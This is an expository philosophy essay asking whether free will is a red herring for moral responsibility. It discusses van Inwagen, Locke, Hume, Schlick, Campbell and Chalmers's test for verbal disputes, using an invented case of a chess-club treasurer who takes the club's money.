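# Is free will a red herring? Moral responsibility and the authorship of choices

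## The free will problem and four ways to call it a red herring

Free will is, roughly, the power people have over their choices when those choices are up to them. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone has it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that Greek and Roman writers asked whether a chain of causes leaves room for free will, medieval writers asked whether God's foreknowledge does, and the worry about causes returned with the rise of science. Outside philosophy, the argument matters mainly because of blame. If a thief's choice was never up to him, it seems unfair to punish or even resent him for it.

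Some philosophers hold the *deflationary view* that the long dispute over free will is largely verbal or tangential, and that the real question is what makes it fair to hold people responsible. "Red herring" is a label for that view, but people use it for at least four different claims, and a good reason to believe one of them may be no reason to believe another.

### Determinism and the ability to do otherwise

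Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single possible future. In *Ginet's Principle*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2025) gives a stricter definition, on which a world is deterministic if no other possible world shares both its laws and its complete state at even one moment. In such a world, the laws and the state of the whole universe at noon yesterday allow only one history. Nobody knows whether the actual world is deterministic. Many people read quantum mechanics as evidence that it is not, but physics has not refuted determinism, and chance among particles might make no difference to brains and decisions.

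The *ability to do otherwise* is an agent's power, at the time of a choice, to take a course other than the one actually taken. The usual phrase for this, "she could have done otherwise", is ambiguous, as van Inwagen (2025) illustrates in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* with the sentence "You could have ended my career." If the speaker is addressing a colleague who babbled carelessly at a press conference, the sentence means that disaster came close. If the colleague knew about a secret bank account and kept quiet, it means that the colleague had the power to end the speaker's career, which is the sense that matters here.

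Determinism seems to take that power away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes van Inwagen's *Consequence Argument* from his book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). According to the argument, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor "what went on before we were born" is up to us, so their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us either.

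His recent restatement makes it easier to see where the weight falls. Call a possible world *reachable* if it might turn out to be the actual one were somebody to do something that he or she is able to do. Then:

1. Every reachable world has the same laws as the actual world.
2. Every reachable world shares at least one momentary state with the actual world.
3. If determinism is true, the actual world is the only world with its laws and any one of its momentary states.
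4. So, if determinism is true, the actual world is the only reachable world, and nobody facing two incompatible courses is both able to take the one and able to take the other.

The logic is sound, and the third line restates the definition. Van Inwagen concedes that the first two lines are substantial metaphysical claims that an opponent may reject. David Lewis rejected the one about laws. He granted that nobody can break a law of nature, but held that a person may be able to do something such that, if she did it, some law would have been broken. Van Inwagen thinks this reply fails, yet he considers the paper containing it the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Thinking about Free Will*.

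The other side is *compatibilism*, the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. *Incompatibilism* is the view that it cannot. *Libertarians* (the term is separate from the political one) are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. The remaining incompatibilists think that people lack free will. They used to base this on determinism, but most now argue that chance events in the brain would not give people the control that free will requires either.

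PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, polled philosophers around the world in late 2020. Of the 1,758 who answered its question on free will, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism and 11.2 per cent the view that there is no free will. Only 2.5 per cent called the question too unclear to answer, and 1 per cent thought there was no fact of the matter. In a narrower group of departments chosen to match a 2009 poll, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, and the share who found the question too unclear fell from 2.8 to 1.7 per cent. These results suggest that few professional philosophers regard the question as empty. But the poll offered three labels and no definition of free will, so two philosophers who both chose compatibilism may have had different things in mind. One might think that people can do otherwise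 even if determinism is true, while another might think that they can't but that blame never depended on that ability.

### Kinds of responsibility

People are *morally responsible* for what they did if they can properly be praised or blamed for it. The word "responsible" has other uses that cause confusion. In van Inwagen's examples, a father may be responsible for his daughter's education, meaning that it is his duty to provide one, or responsible for her poor education, meaning that it is his fault. A hurricane can be responsible for wrecking a city, and an infant for ruining a shirt, in the sense of having caused the damage, but nobody blames either for it.

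Moral responsibility itself divides further into attributability and accountability. An action is *attributable* to a person when it expresses that person's own character or values. *Accountability* requires more, because it makes it fair for others to make demands on a person and to blame or sanction them. A person can be responsible in the first sense but not the second. Albert Einstein told an interviewer in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing, since forces beyond his control had determined everything. One can agree with him and still call him an exceptionally original thinker, because originality was a trait of his whether or not he deserved praise for it. Caruso and Pereboom use this example in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, where they deny that anyone deserves credit or blame in the deepest sense. They think the real dispute is about accountability, specifically whether people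 *basically* deserve the blame that comes with it.

*Basic desert* is Derk Pereboom's term. In his formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) reproduces, an agent is responsible in this sense if the action belongs to her closely enough to make her deserve blame, provided she understood its wrongness, or praise, provided she understood its merit. She would deserve it "just because she has performed the action", given that understanding, and not because blaming her does some good or because people would agree to a rule that allowed it. One way to test whether someone believes in basic desert is to have them imagine an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after death, when this can no longer deter, reform or comfort anybody. Anyone who thinks the judge should still treat the murderer even slightly worse than the nurse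 believes in basic desert. A *responsibility sceptic* denies that anyone is responsible in this sense. Such a sceptic may still ask wrongdoers for reasons and apologies, and may support locking up dangerous people, on the ground that these things protect victims, mend relationships and improve characters.

### The treasurer

In an invented case, the treasurer of a small chess club empties its account of £5,000. The story has four versions.

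- **Gunpoint.** A robber holds a gun to her head until she withdraws the money and hands it over.
- **Delusion.** She is psychotic, and is certain that the bank is about to burn down and that the members have begged her to rescue their savings.
- **Greed.** She wants a better car, knows that the money is not hers and reckons that nobody will check the books before spring.
- **Childhood.** She has the same want, the same knowledge and the same plan, but her greed grew out of years of beatings and hunger in a house where she lost whatever she did not grab.

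The treasurer causes the loss in every version. Most people would excuse her at gunpoint and under the delusion, blame her for plain greed, and hesitate over the childhood. Determinism cannot account for this pattern, since if it is true, it is true in every version. The ability to do otherwise cannot account for it either, at least not by itself, because the treasurer at gunpoint could have refused and risked being shot, and most people would still excuse her. These facts make the deflationary view attractive. The ordinary grounds for excusing people seem to be threats, madness and ignorance, which philosophers can study without settling anything about the laws of nature.

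The childhood version supports the opposite conclusion. It differs from the plain greed version only in tracing the treasurer's greed further back. In the plain version, her greed came from somewhere too. If learning where one woman's greed came from weakens the case for blaming her, then not knowing where the other's came from is a poor reason for confidence in blaming her.

### Four claims under one name

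The *verbal claim* is that the phrase "free will" has no agreed meaning and that philosophers can do without it. Van Inwagen is its bluntest defender. He argues that in ordinary speech, people who act "of their own free will" merely act without coercion. Beyond that, the phrase is a scholarly term that has spread to newspapers and lost nearly all its meaning. Philosophers of the 1960s used it as an abbreviation, and by acting freely they meant doing something when one could have done otherwise. Later writers mistook the abbreviation for a theory and tried to improve it. Some added that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her actions, others said that free will is whatever blame requires, and the phrase came to mean several things. Van Inwagen says that he could rewrite *An Essay on Free Will* without the word "free" and lose none of its arguments.

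As that last boast shows, the verbal claim alone does little to deflate the problem. Van Inwagen restates the old difficulty as two questions that never use the word. If determinism is true, is someone who is deciding between two incompatible courses of action ever able to take each of them? And if nobody ever has that ability, has anything ever been anyone's fault? Moritz Schlick, a leading figure of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers hostile to metaphysics, went much further. According to *The History and Philosophy of Free Will* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2025), he held that the paradoxes largely dissolve once the terms are clear. To get from van Inwagen's position to Schlick's, one has to show that no dispute remains once the word is dropped.

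The *alternatives claim* is that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. Its best-known form is John Martin Fischer's *semicompatibilism*, which holds that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if the ability to do otherwise is not. Fischer draws on Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who seem blameworthy although they had no alternative. If the claim is true, the greedy treasurer would be to blame even if the Consequence Argument succeeded, because what matters is how she came to take the money. Determinism might still undermine responsibility in another way, for instance by placing the origin of her greed outside her.

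Van Inwagen accepts the verbal claim and rejects this one. His argument concerns a friend, Henry, who promised to feed his cat and let it starve, but it also applies to the treasurer. If it is her fault that the club is broke, then there is something she should have done but didn't, such as leaving the money alone. If she should have left it alone, then "Leave it alone" was the right answer when she was wondering what to do. But advice is right only if the person is able to take it. If someone with a couple of hundred dollars asks where to take a date tonight, naming the best restaurant in the world doesn't help, because it is in Paris. So if the treasurer was never able to act otherwise, the loss is not her fault.

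The ability may be one the person had long before the act. Van Inwagen imagines an ambulance driver who goes to the wrong address because methamphetamine has ruined his memory. He cannot do better that night, but he is to blame because he took the drug knowing its effects. The step about advice is the most open to attack. A critic can say that "should" means one thing when we judge a past act and another when we advise someone about a future one, so a treasurer might have done what she should not have, even if advising her would have been pointless. Van Inwagen doubts that "should" has two such meanings, but the argument depends on its having only one.

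The *practice claim* is that holding people responsible needs no support from metaphysics. P. F. Strawson, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make it respectable, began from resentment, gratitude and the other *reactive attitudes*, which are responses to the good or ill will people show one another. The club's members resent the greedy treasurer because she treated them with contempt, and it would be odd for them to consult physics first. Bonicalzi and De Caro find a similar thought in Hume, for whom responsibility is rooted in sentiments of approval and disapproval towards people's settled characters. Schlick and others instead defended the practice by its effects on future conduct. Sceptics reply that a practice can be deep-seated and still treat people unfairly. Caruso and Pereboom would keep the parts that aim at reconciliation and reform and give up those that treat suffering as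 deserved. They think we cannot tell which parts are fair without asking what control people have.

The constructive claim, the *authorship claim*, is that we should ask whether people author their choices in the way accountability requires. Authorship is the relation between a person and a choice that makes the choice the person's own. The deluded treasurer is a poor candidate for authorship and the greedy one a good candidate, and a theory should explain why. It is difficult to do so without reviving the free will problem. If accountability requires *ultimate authorship*, the treasurer must also be answerable for whatever made her choose as she did. Her childhood would then bear on whether she is accountable, and the same would be true of everyone else.

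Many philosophers now define free will as the control a person needs to be morally responsible. On that definition, the authorship claim restates the question of free will rather than replacing it, and can at most show that the older question about determinism and the ability to do otherwise is a red herring. On the 1960s definition, the claim does change the subject.

Since the claims are separate, philosophers can combine them in unexpected ways. Pereboom has built cases to show that a lack of alternatives is not what removes an agent's responsibility, but he is still a sceptic because he thinks people lack control over the sources of their actions. Fischer agrees with him about alternatives but disagrees about blame. Bruce Waller reverses Fischer's position, keeping free will and giving up moral responsibility. A follower of Strawson can hold that blame needs no metaphysical justification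 and still find the phrase "free will" adequate.

Mark Balaguer, a philosopher at California State University, Los Angeles, even reverses the charge. He argues that the questions of what free will is and which kinds of freedom moral responsibility requires are essentially irrelevant to the metaphysics of human beings, so talk of responsibility distracts anyone who wants to know what human beings are like.

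## Locke, Hume and Schlick: free will as a confusion about words

Dropping the words "free will" does not end the dispute, because van Inwagen can restate it without them. To show that nothing is left to argue about, one has to find the mistake that makes people think there is a problem. John Locke, David Hume and Moritz Schlick each named such a mistake. Schlick also proposed a replacement question, and much of the criticism of him concerns his answer to it.

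### Locke: freedom belongs to people

In the chapter "Of Power" in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke argued that philosophers had applied the word "free" to the wrong thing. The will is a person's power to prefer one course to another, and freedom is the power to act or not to act as one prefers. A power cannot itself have powers, so asking whether the will is free makes no more sense than asking whether someone's sleep is swift or his virtue square. Locke concluded that the question is "not proper" to ask of the will and should be asked of the man. Information Philosopher's *The Pseudo-Problem of Free Will*, a web page whose own author thinks the problem is real, quotes this conclusion. According to the page, Locke also called the old question "unintelligible", as Thomas Hobbes had before him.

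The proper question often has an easy answer. Locke imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and then locked in. He wakes, is delighted and stays, not knowing that the door is locked. He stays willingly, but he is not free to leave, since he could not go if he preferred to. Freedom in Locke's sense therefore depends both on doing what one wants and on what would happen if one wanted something else.

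Someone can accept all this and still ask whether a person is free to *prefer* one thing or the other, as well as free to act on the preference. Locke anticipated the question and thought it absurd. If we were free to will only because we had first willed to will, that earlier act of will would need another before it, and so on without end. The regress is a real difficulty for anyone who says that we must choose our choices. But we can ask whether more than one choice was open at the moment of choosing without assuming any earlier choices. Locke's point about grammar rules out one bad way of stating the problem, but not van Inwagen's.

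### Hume: two definitions and no quarrel

Hume was just as impatient. Morris Lazerowitz and Alice Ambrose, in *Free Will*, quote his remark that the dispute had led philosophers into "a labyrinth of obscure sophistry", so that a sensible reader might well refuse to listen to it. In his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) he gave a reason for suspecting that the dispute was about words. He argued that people's minds are much alike and that everyone has observed human action. If people argue for centuries about a matter of common experience and settle nothing, they probably attach different ideas to the same terms. He exempted questions beyond experience, such as the origin of worlds, where people could disagree for ever without any ambiguity.

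Hume called an event *necessary* if events of its kind regularly follow events of some other kind, and observers come to infer the one from the other. He held that nobody has ever perceived any further force in a cause. In this sense, he argued, everyone already treats human conduct as necessary. A prisoner planning an escape, for example, expects the gaoler to be as unyielding as the walls, and would rather try to break through the stone than to persuade him. Hume defined *liberty* as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", so that we can stay still if we choose to and move if we choose to. He thought everyone grants this power to anybody who is not a prisoner in chains. The same action can be both necessary and free in these senses, and since everybody grants both, Hume concluded that the dispute had only ever been about words.

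Hume's conclusion follows if his definitions capture what the parties meant. A libertarian will say that his definition of liberty doesn't, because it covers what would happen if a person chose differently but not whether she could have chosen differently. The length of the dispute doesn't show that it is verbal either, since a question may also stay open because it is hard. Hume lacked a way to check whether a dispute is verbal without first assuming one side's definitions, and David Chalmers has since proposed one.

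### Schlick's two confusions

Schlick (1939), in *Problems of Ethics*, starts from the rule that to give the meaning of a word is to describe the conditions under which people actually use it, and that a philosopher who invents his own meaning achieves nothing. He discusses free will in Chapter VII, "When Is a Man Responsible?", only because others had made it part of the subject, and he was embarrassed to do so. As Sofia Bonicalzi (2024) recounts in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?*, he believed that Hume had settled the matter and that the continuing flow of literature on it was one of the great scandals of philosophy. He consoled himself that repeating what others had already said better might help to stop that flow.

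He opposed the following argument. If every event follows unchangeable laws, a person's decisions follow from her character and motives. Her motives come from outside her, and her character comes from inborn tendencies and everything that has happened to her since birth. She controls neither her motives nor her character, so her decisions are inevitable and she is not responsible for them. Responsibility therefore requires a will exempt from causal law.

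Schlick traced this argument to two confusions, one of them about the word "law". The laws of a state are commands, and they exist because some citizens want to do what the laws forbid. In the German original, *Fragen der Ethik* (1930), Schlick explains every "ought" similarly, as the wish of someone else who has the power to reward or punish. Laws of nature only describe what happens, so astronomers who write down how the planets move are not giving them orders. Schlick thought that the laws of psychology are descriptions too. His own example was a *law of motivation*, according to which people choose whichever prospect is most pleasant to them. This law also covers a child who gives her friend the larger piece of cake, because the thought of the friend's disappointment makes the larger piece less attractive to her. The law describes which desire was stronger, but does not force her to give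 away cake that she is set on keeping.

The other confusion is between having no exceptions and being irresistible. Causal laws have no exceptions, and philosophers slide from there to the idea that causes compel their effects. But having no exceptions means only that the effect always follows. Since freedom is the opposite of compulsion, a philosopher who mistakes regularity for compulsion will also mistake irregularity for freedom and look for uncaused choices. Some people were looking for them in quantum mechanics, which was new when Schlick wrote. He replied that chance in physics would make predictions less certain but would not make anyone freer.

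For Schlick, people are free when nothing prevents them from acting on their natural desires. Locks and threats take this freedom away, and so can mental illness, which he regarded as a kind of inner compulsion, but the mere fact that our actions have causes does not. Hume had used "liberty" of the will as well as of conduct, and Schlick simplified this by confining freedom to conduct. Whether we have it is then hardly a philosophical question, since sometimes we can do what we want and sometimes we can't.

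### The person whom a motive can reach

Even if causes do not compel, responsibility might require more than the absence of compulsion. In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, a reply to Schlick's chapter, the Glasgow libertarian Campbell (1951) notes that Schlick saw this gap and tried to close it by analysing what "responsible" means.

According to Schlick, people who ask who is responsible for something want to know whom to punish or reward. He rejected retaliation as a reason for punishing and thought it barbaric to suppose that inflicting more pain could make up for pain already suffered. He defended punishment as "an educative measure" that creates motives to keep the wrongdoer from repeating the act and others from imitating it. Finding the right person does not require tracing the act to its origin. A great-grandparent may have passed on the vicious tendency, but nobody can measure how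 much that contributed, and the great-grandparent is out of reach of punishment. The responsible person is the one in whom the causes came together and "upon whom the motive must have acted".

Schlick could then argue, against the libertarians, that responsibility requires causation. If choices had no causes, punishment and reward could not influence them, and it would be pointless to hold anyone responsible. Hume had similarly argued that we blame people for acts that come from their characters, which an uncaused act would not do. Bonicalzi quotes Karl Popper's protest that it is dogmatic, even absurd, to suppose that nothing lies between determinism and pure chance. A cause might, for example, make a choice likely without fixing it, and punishment could still influence a treasurer by making theft less likely without ruling it out.

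The treasurer who empties the chess club's account is a good test of Schlick's answer. If she acts at gunpoint, the motive to change is the robber's, and punishing her would teach her nothing because she already has no wish to repeat the experience. If she acts under the delusion that she is rescuing the members' savings, threats are unlikely to influence her. If she acts from greed, she is the sort of person Schlick had in mind. She had already worked out that nobody would check the books before spring, so she would also have considered the prospect of a January audit and a criminal charge. In the childhood version, that prospect would have influenced her just as much. By Schlick's answer, she is then exactly as responsible as the plainly greedy treasurer, and the people who beat her are remote causes, like the great-grandparent.

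The first three verdicts match what most people think, though not always for the same reasons. If a state threatened twenty years in prison for any treasurer who gave in to a robber, some would refuse to hand over the money. Schlick can answer that such a law would do more harm than good, but then the robbed treasurer's excuse depends on the harm of punishing her. Most people would say instead that nobody could fairly ask her to die for £5,000. The aim of deterring others also gives no reason by itself to spare the deluded treasurer, since seeing even her go to prison might deter the club's next treasurer.

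### Campbell on the charge of confusion

The Vienna Circle had held that a question is meaningless if no observation could bear on its answer. By 1951, even sympathisers treated this principle only as a convenient rule of method. Campbell complained that they still called free will a pseudo-problem, even though they had given up their grounds for saying so. He thought the charge now had to be judged on the details of the free will problem itself.

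Campbell's main objection is that hardly anybody makes either of the two confusions. People think that determinism threatens responsibility because it seems to imply that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and they can think so without imagining that the laws of nature force anyone to act. Campbell admits that they may be wrong that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, or wrong that determinism rules out that ability. But telling them that laws of nature describe and do not command gives them no reason to change their minds on either point.

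This objection is to the diagnosis of confusion, and it succeeds whatever one thinks of punishment. Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument supports Campbell, since it makes no reference to compulsion. Schlick's own statement of the opposing argument also rests on the point that people control neither their characters nor their motives, which the distinction between two kinds of law does not address. Some people may well infer "force" from "law", and his remarks correct that mistake. To answer everyone else, a compatibilist has to argue, as David Lewis did, about what people are able to do.

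### Dogs, the dead and the badly brought up

Campbell next objects to Schlick's theory of responsibility, testing it by Schlick's own rule of asking how people use the word. If a dog runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch, punishment would improve its conduct, so Schlick should call the dog morally responsible, though nobody would describe it that way. Schlick might reply that he meant only people whom one can influence by promises and threats made in advance, and that smacking a dog is a different kind of influence. That would exclude the dog, but it would still count small children as morally responsible, since they understand threats.

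The dog example is a problem for Schlick, but it gives Campbell little support. Campbell thinks we excuse the dog because it "couldn't help it", since its act was one link in a chain of causes, and he concludes that we require freedom from causes in human beings. But we may excuse the dog because it has no idea that stealing is wrong, and we would still excuse it for that reason if we learned that dogs' choices were uncaused.

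Another difficulty is that historians blame people who died centuries ago, although no punishment can now improve them. One might amend the theory so that a person is responsible if punishment could in principle have affected her motives, whether or not anyone can punish her. Campbell doubted that Schlick could accept this, because on Schlick's theory the whole point of responsibility is to control future conduct. Bonicalzi thinks this objection is weak. She argues that Schlick cared about whether the responsible person could in theory be identified, much as verificationists asked only that a statement be testable in theory. The amendment gives the right answer about the dead, but it makes it harder to explain why anyone should care about that answer, unless blaming the dead teaches the living something. It is also hard to reconcile with Schlick's remark that the great-grandparent does not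 count partly because we can't reach him.

The effect of a bad upbringing on blame is harder to explain on Schlick's theory. People blame a wrongdoer less if his parents were vicious or his early surroundings were harmful. On Schlick's theory they should do so only if he is harder to influence, and Campbell sees no reason to believe that such people are harder or easier to influence than others. This is why Schlick's answer gives no way to distinguish the two greedy treasurers. He could reply that people are wrong to blame such a wrongdoer less, but then he would be correcting the ordinary use of "responsible" rather than describing it.

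Campbell's last case is a sincere but muddle-headed man who, at great cost to himself, does what he takes to be his duty and endangers the public. We might think it right to penalize him to change his ways, which is punishment as Schlick defines it. But we wouldn't think him wicked, and might even admire him. If it can be right to punish a man in this sense without thinking him blameworthy, then "Who is to be punished?" and "Who is to blame?" are different questions. Campbell suspects that Schlick's equation of the two looks plausible only because readers take "punishment" in its usual sense, which includes paying someone back for a wrong. Rolston (1975), in *Schlick's Responsible man*, also concluded that the theory fails, and with it Schlick's hope of keeping responsibility within ethics as an applied science.

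Schlick could recommend his meaning as an improvement instead of claiming to report what people mean, much as Manuel Vargas now recommends a forward-looking theory that openly revises the ordinary idea. But then he could no longer accuse his opponents of confusion. That accusation depends on showing that responsibility, as people already understand it, requires only freedom from compulsion. If he is giving the word a new meaning, his opponents may have reasoned well with the old one.

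### Could she have chosen otherwise?

Campbell, like van Inwagen in the argument about the starved cat, reasons from what people ought to have done to what they could have done, and concludes that we rightly blame someone only if she could have acted otherwise. He adds that she could have acted otherwise only if her choice was not the inevitable result of earlier causes.

Most of his opponents accepted the conclusion but denied the addition. They said that "could have acted otherwise" contains a hidden "if". P. H. Nowell-Smith held that nobody ever means that the person could have done something else with the same character and in the same circumstances. Campbell took him to mean that she could have if her character or circumstances had been different. He replied that we learn nothing about her from this, because we are judging this treasurer in this situation, and what a more honest woman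 would have done has no bearing on whether the treasurer is to blame.

G. E. Moore had suggested a better reading, that she would have acted otherwise *if she had chosen to*. Schlick held much the same view. He wrote that the feeling that I could have acted differently shows only that I would have done so had I wanted something else, and never that I could have wanted something else with the same motives. Campbell agrees that Moore's condition matters. If a man promises to meet us at two o'clock and breaks his leg at one, we don't blame him for staying away, because he could not have come even if he had chosen to. But Campbell denies that the condition is enough. Nobody doubts that a liar would have told the truth had he chosen to, yet we can still sensibly ask whether he could have done otherwise, and Campbell thinks the answer must be yes before we blame him. The question must therefore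 be whether he could have *chosen* otherwise, with no "if" attached. Likewise, everyone knows that the greedy treasurer could easily have left the money alone had she chosen to, so anyone who still wonders whether she could have helped it is wondering about her choice.

He finds support in the allowances we make for bad upbringing, arguing that if we blame people less when their past made it very difficult to act well, we should not blame them at all when it made acting well impossible. The step from difficult to impossible is open to doubt. If determinism is true, both greedy treasurers were bound to take the money, but one may have faced a much stronger temptation. We may be allowing for the strength of the temptation, which differs between them, and not for determinism, which applies equally to both.

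Campbell also suspected his opponents of reasoning backwards. They were sure that moral responsibility exists and that uncaused choices do not, so they concluded that responsibility cannot require such choices. He asked them to settle what responsibility requires before asking whether anybody meets the requirement. Responsibility sceptics have done this and concluded that nobody does, which Campbell would have rejected.

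The weak point in Campbell's case is his appeal to what people mean. He concedes that an ordinary person who has never thought about science or theology probably means only that someone could have acted otherwise if she had chosen to, with no obstacle such as a broken leg or a locked door. Only people who have reflected on the idea that causal laws or an all-knowing God might govern every event ask whether the choice itself could have been different. Campbell thinks their view is the one that counts, and that a philosopher who agrees with the uneducated here should feel uneasy. But he refuted Schlick by appealing to how people ordinarily talk about dogs and historical figures, and he sets ordinary talk aside on the point that decides his own case. Bonicalzi adds that more recent researchers have found everyday ideas of free will far less clearly libertarian than Campbell supposed. Campbell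 can reply that blame always required the absence of every obstacle and that reflection only makes people notice one they had overlooked, but a follower of Schlick will say that reflection has added a new requirement for blame.

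## A test for whether the dispute is verbal

Schlick and Campbell each claimed to know what people mean by "responsible", and each could point to ordinary talk that the other had to explain away. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers proposes a way to tell, without first settling what the words mean, whether two people disagree about anything besides words. Free will is the first philosophical problem he tries it on.

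### When a dispute is about words

Chalmers begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Everyone agrees where both were at each moment, so once someone separates the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

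Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence *broadly verbal* when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. If it arises only partly for that reason, the dispute is partly verbal. He thinks it is too narrow to define a verbal dispute as one in which the two sides mean different things by the same sentence. Suppose two friends agree that Sue said something false but believed it, and agree about how badly she behaved. One of them says that she lied, because he carelessly assumes that any false statement is a lie, though he would take the word back if he thought about it. He may have the same concept of lying as his friend and simply have made a mistake about it, yet they disagree only about whether "lie" is the right word.

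On this definition, no question is verbal in itself, because people can dispute the same sentence for different reasons. Two people who disagree about "The man goes round the squirrel" are having a factual dispute if one of them thinks the animal was a mouse. So one could show that particular philosophers have been arguing about words, but not that the free will problem itself is verbal. Verbal disputes can still matter. Two people may agree about everything an interrogator did and disagree only about whether to call it torture, and a great deal can depend on whose description is accepted.

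### Barring the word

James settled his dispute by distinguishing two senses, which is difficult with words that people cannot define. Chalmers's *method of elimination* does not require definitions. It has three steps:

1. Forbid both parties to use the suspect term, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the term on which they still disagree, and whose truth or falsity is part of what they were arguing about.
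3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

If the new sentence contains another suspect word, the parties bar that word too and repeat the test. Roughly, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the old one too.

Suppose two members of a chess club disagree about whether their treasurer is a thief. If they stop using the word "thief", they may find that one thinks she withdrew the money and the other thinks the bank made an error, so their disagreement is real. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet, by contrast, can agree about its size, its orbit and everything else astronomers measure, which leaves them little to discuss except how to use the word "planet".

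Chalmers has a special version of the test for questions of the form "What is X?", called the *subscript gambit*. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They give up the word "freedom" and call these abilities freedom1 and freedom2. They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom2, or whether freedom1 is what people truly value. But if they agree that freedom1 has some value and brings a diluted kind of responsibility, and that freedom2 would be worth much more, their dispute was only about the word.

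If someone still asks which of the two is *really* freedom, Chalmers replies that this is a question about usage, and that once the parties agree about everything else, nothing but usage depends on the answer. Even if somebody offered a prize that paid only if freedom is freedom1, the judges could decide whether to award it by studying how people talk. A dispute about the exact position of one particle is normally just as pointless, but if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on that particle, studying how people talk would not help.

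This limits what either Schlick or Campbell could have shown by being right about ordinary speech. If the ordinary concept turned out to be freedom1, that would be some evidence that freedom1 is what we value, but we would still have to ask whether it is worth valuing and whether it is enough to make blame fair.

### Three pairs of philosophers

Chalmers forbids compatibilists and incompatibilists the phrase "free will" and suggests, tentatively, how the test would turn out for three pairs.

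P. F. Strawson and his son Galen probably still disagree. The father held that our practice of holding people responsible needs no support from metaphysics, while the son holds that nobody can be truly responsible for anything. They may mean different things by "responsible", so the test must be applied to that word too. The philosopher Stephen Morris quotes Galen Strawson as explaining that true responsibility would make it at least intelligible that eternal torment in hell could be just. His father had nothing so extreme in mind. But Morris also quotes P. F. Strawson's remark that our readiness to accept an offender's suffering is "all of a piece" with attitudes such as resentment. So even without the word "responsible", the two can disagree about whether it would be fair to let the greedy treasurer suffer for what she did if the origins of her greed were never up to her.

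The dispute between J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom over free will may be verbal. Smart, a utilitarian, defended praise and blame by their effects. Pereboom denies basic desert but accepts that holding people to account can protect and reform. Chalmers suggests that they could agree that determinism leaves room for one degree of responsibility and rules out a higher degree, the kind that would justify retribution. Smart would say that the lower degree is enough for free will, and Pereboom would say that it isn't. They could agree that the treasurer should repay the money, that it makes sense to reproach her, and that she does not deserve to suffer just for having taken it. They might still disagree about how harshly a court may treat her in order to deter other treasurers. But settling that would not change either man's mind about free will and determinism, so by Chalmers's criterion it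 isn't part of their dispute. Daniel Dennett, another compatibilist, has conceded that a sceptic who accepted his moral outlook would differ from him "only terminologically".

The third pair is John Martin Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, whom Chalmers cites as philosophers whose underlying question is what an agent could have done. Fischer is an awkward example because he is quite sympathetic to the Consequence Argument and disagrees with van Inwagen mainly over whether blame requires the ability to do otherwise. David Lewis would have been a better opponent for van Inwagen. Lewis held that the treasurer may have been able to leave the money alone even if determinism is true, while van Inwagen holds that if determinism is true, she was not able to. They can disagree about this without mentioning free will.

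Hume thought the whole dispute was about words. By Chalmers's test, he may have been right about some of the disputants, but Lewis and van Inwagen disagree about more than words, as do the two Strawsons.

### Van Inwagen's two problems

Van Inwagen also wants philosophers to stop using the phrase "free will", but for a different reason. Chalmers expects to find several useful concepts related to a word like "free", while van Inwagen thinks there is no concept of free will at all. He contrasts two kinds of definition. An *analytical* definition tries to capture a concept that people already have, so it can fail, as the definition of knowledge as justified true belief famously did. An *abbreviatory* definition, such as the one that philosophers of the 1960s gave of acting freely, only lets us say something in fewer words, so it can't fail in this way. Van Inwagen thinks it makes no more sense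 to object that their definition misses what free will really is than to object that "realism" really means belief in Platonic universals and not belief in a material world outside the mind.

One of van Inwagen's targets is the libertarian Robert Kane, who argues that philosophers will never settle whether the ability to do otherwise is compatible with determinism. Fortunately, Kane thinks, there is more to the concept of free will, which also requires ultimate responsibility for what one does. Van Inwagen replies that the concept of free will doesn't exist, so there can't be more to it.

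Perhaps ordinary speakers have such a concept even if philosophers invented the term. Van Inwagen imagines Sally, who reads in the newspaper that psychologists have shown free will to be an illusion. She thinks she understands this, and she doesn't take it to mean that people always act under coercion. He says that "free will" means as little when she uses it as "energy" does in the claim that acupuncture corrects the body's flows of energy. He concedes that ordinary people would deny free will to anyone whose conscious decisions had no influence on what he did, but this is only a necessary condition for free will and doesn't give the phrase a meaning.

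This part of his case is open to doubt, since people can have a vague concept without being able to say much about it. His proposal does not depend on it, though. He can state what he cares about without the phrase, as two problems:

1. Someone is trying to decide between two courses of action, A and B, that rule each other out. Suppose that determinism is true. Is it possible that she is able to pursue A and also able to pursue B?
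2. Suppose that nobody in that position ever has both abilities, so that everyone who deliberates between two such courses is unable to pursue at least one of them. Has anything then ever been anyone's fault, and is anyone ever to blame for anything?

Van Inwagen says that the two problems together come close to what philosophers of the 1960s called the problem of free will and determinism. He writes "able to" because "could have" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity has led some compatibilists to suppose that their opponents begin by assuming that a blameworthy person might have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. He says that incompatibilists assumed only that she was able to act differently, and concluded from this that she might have done so in exactly the same circumstances. In the second problem he writes of fault and blame because "responsibility" can also mean duty.

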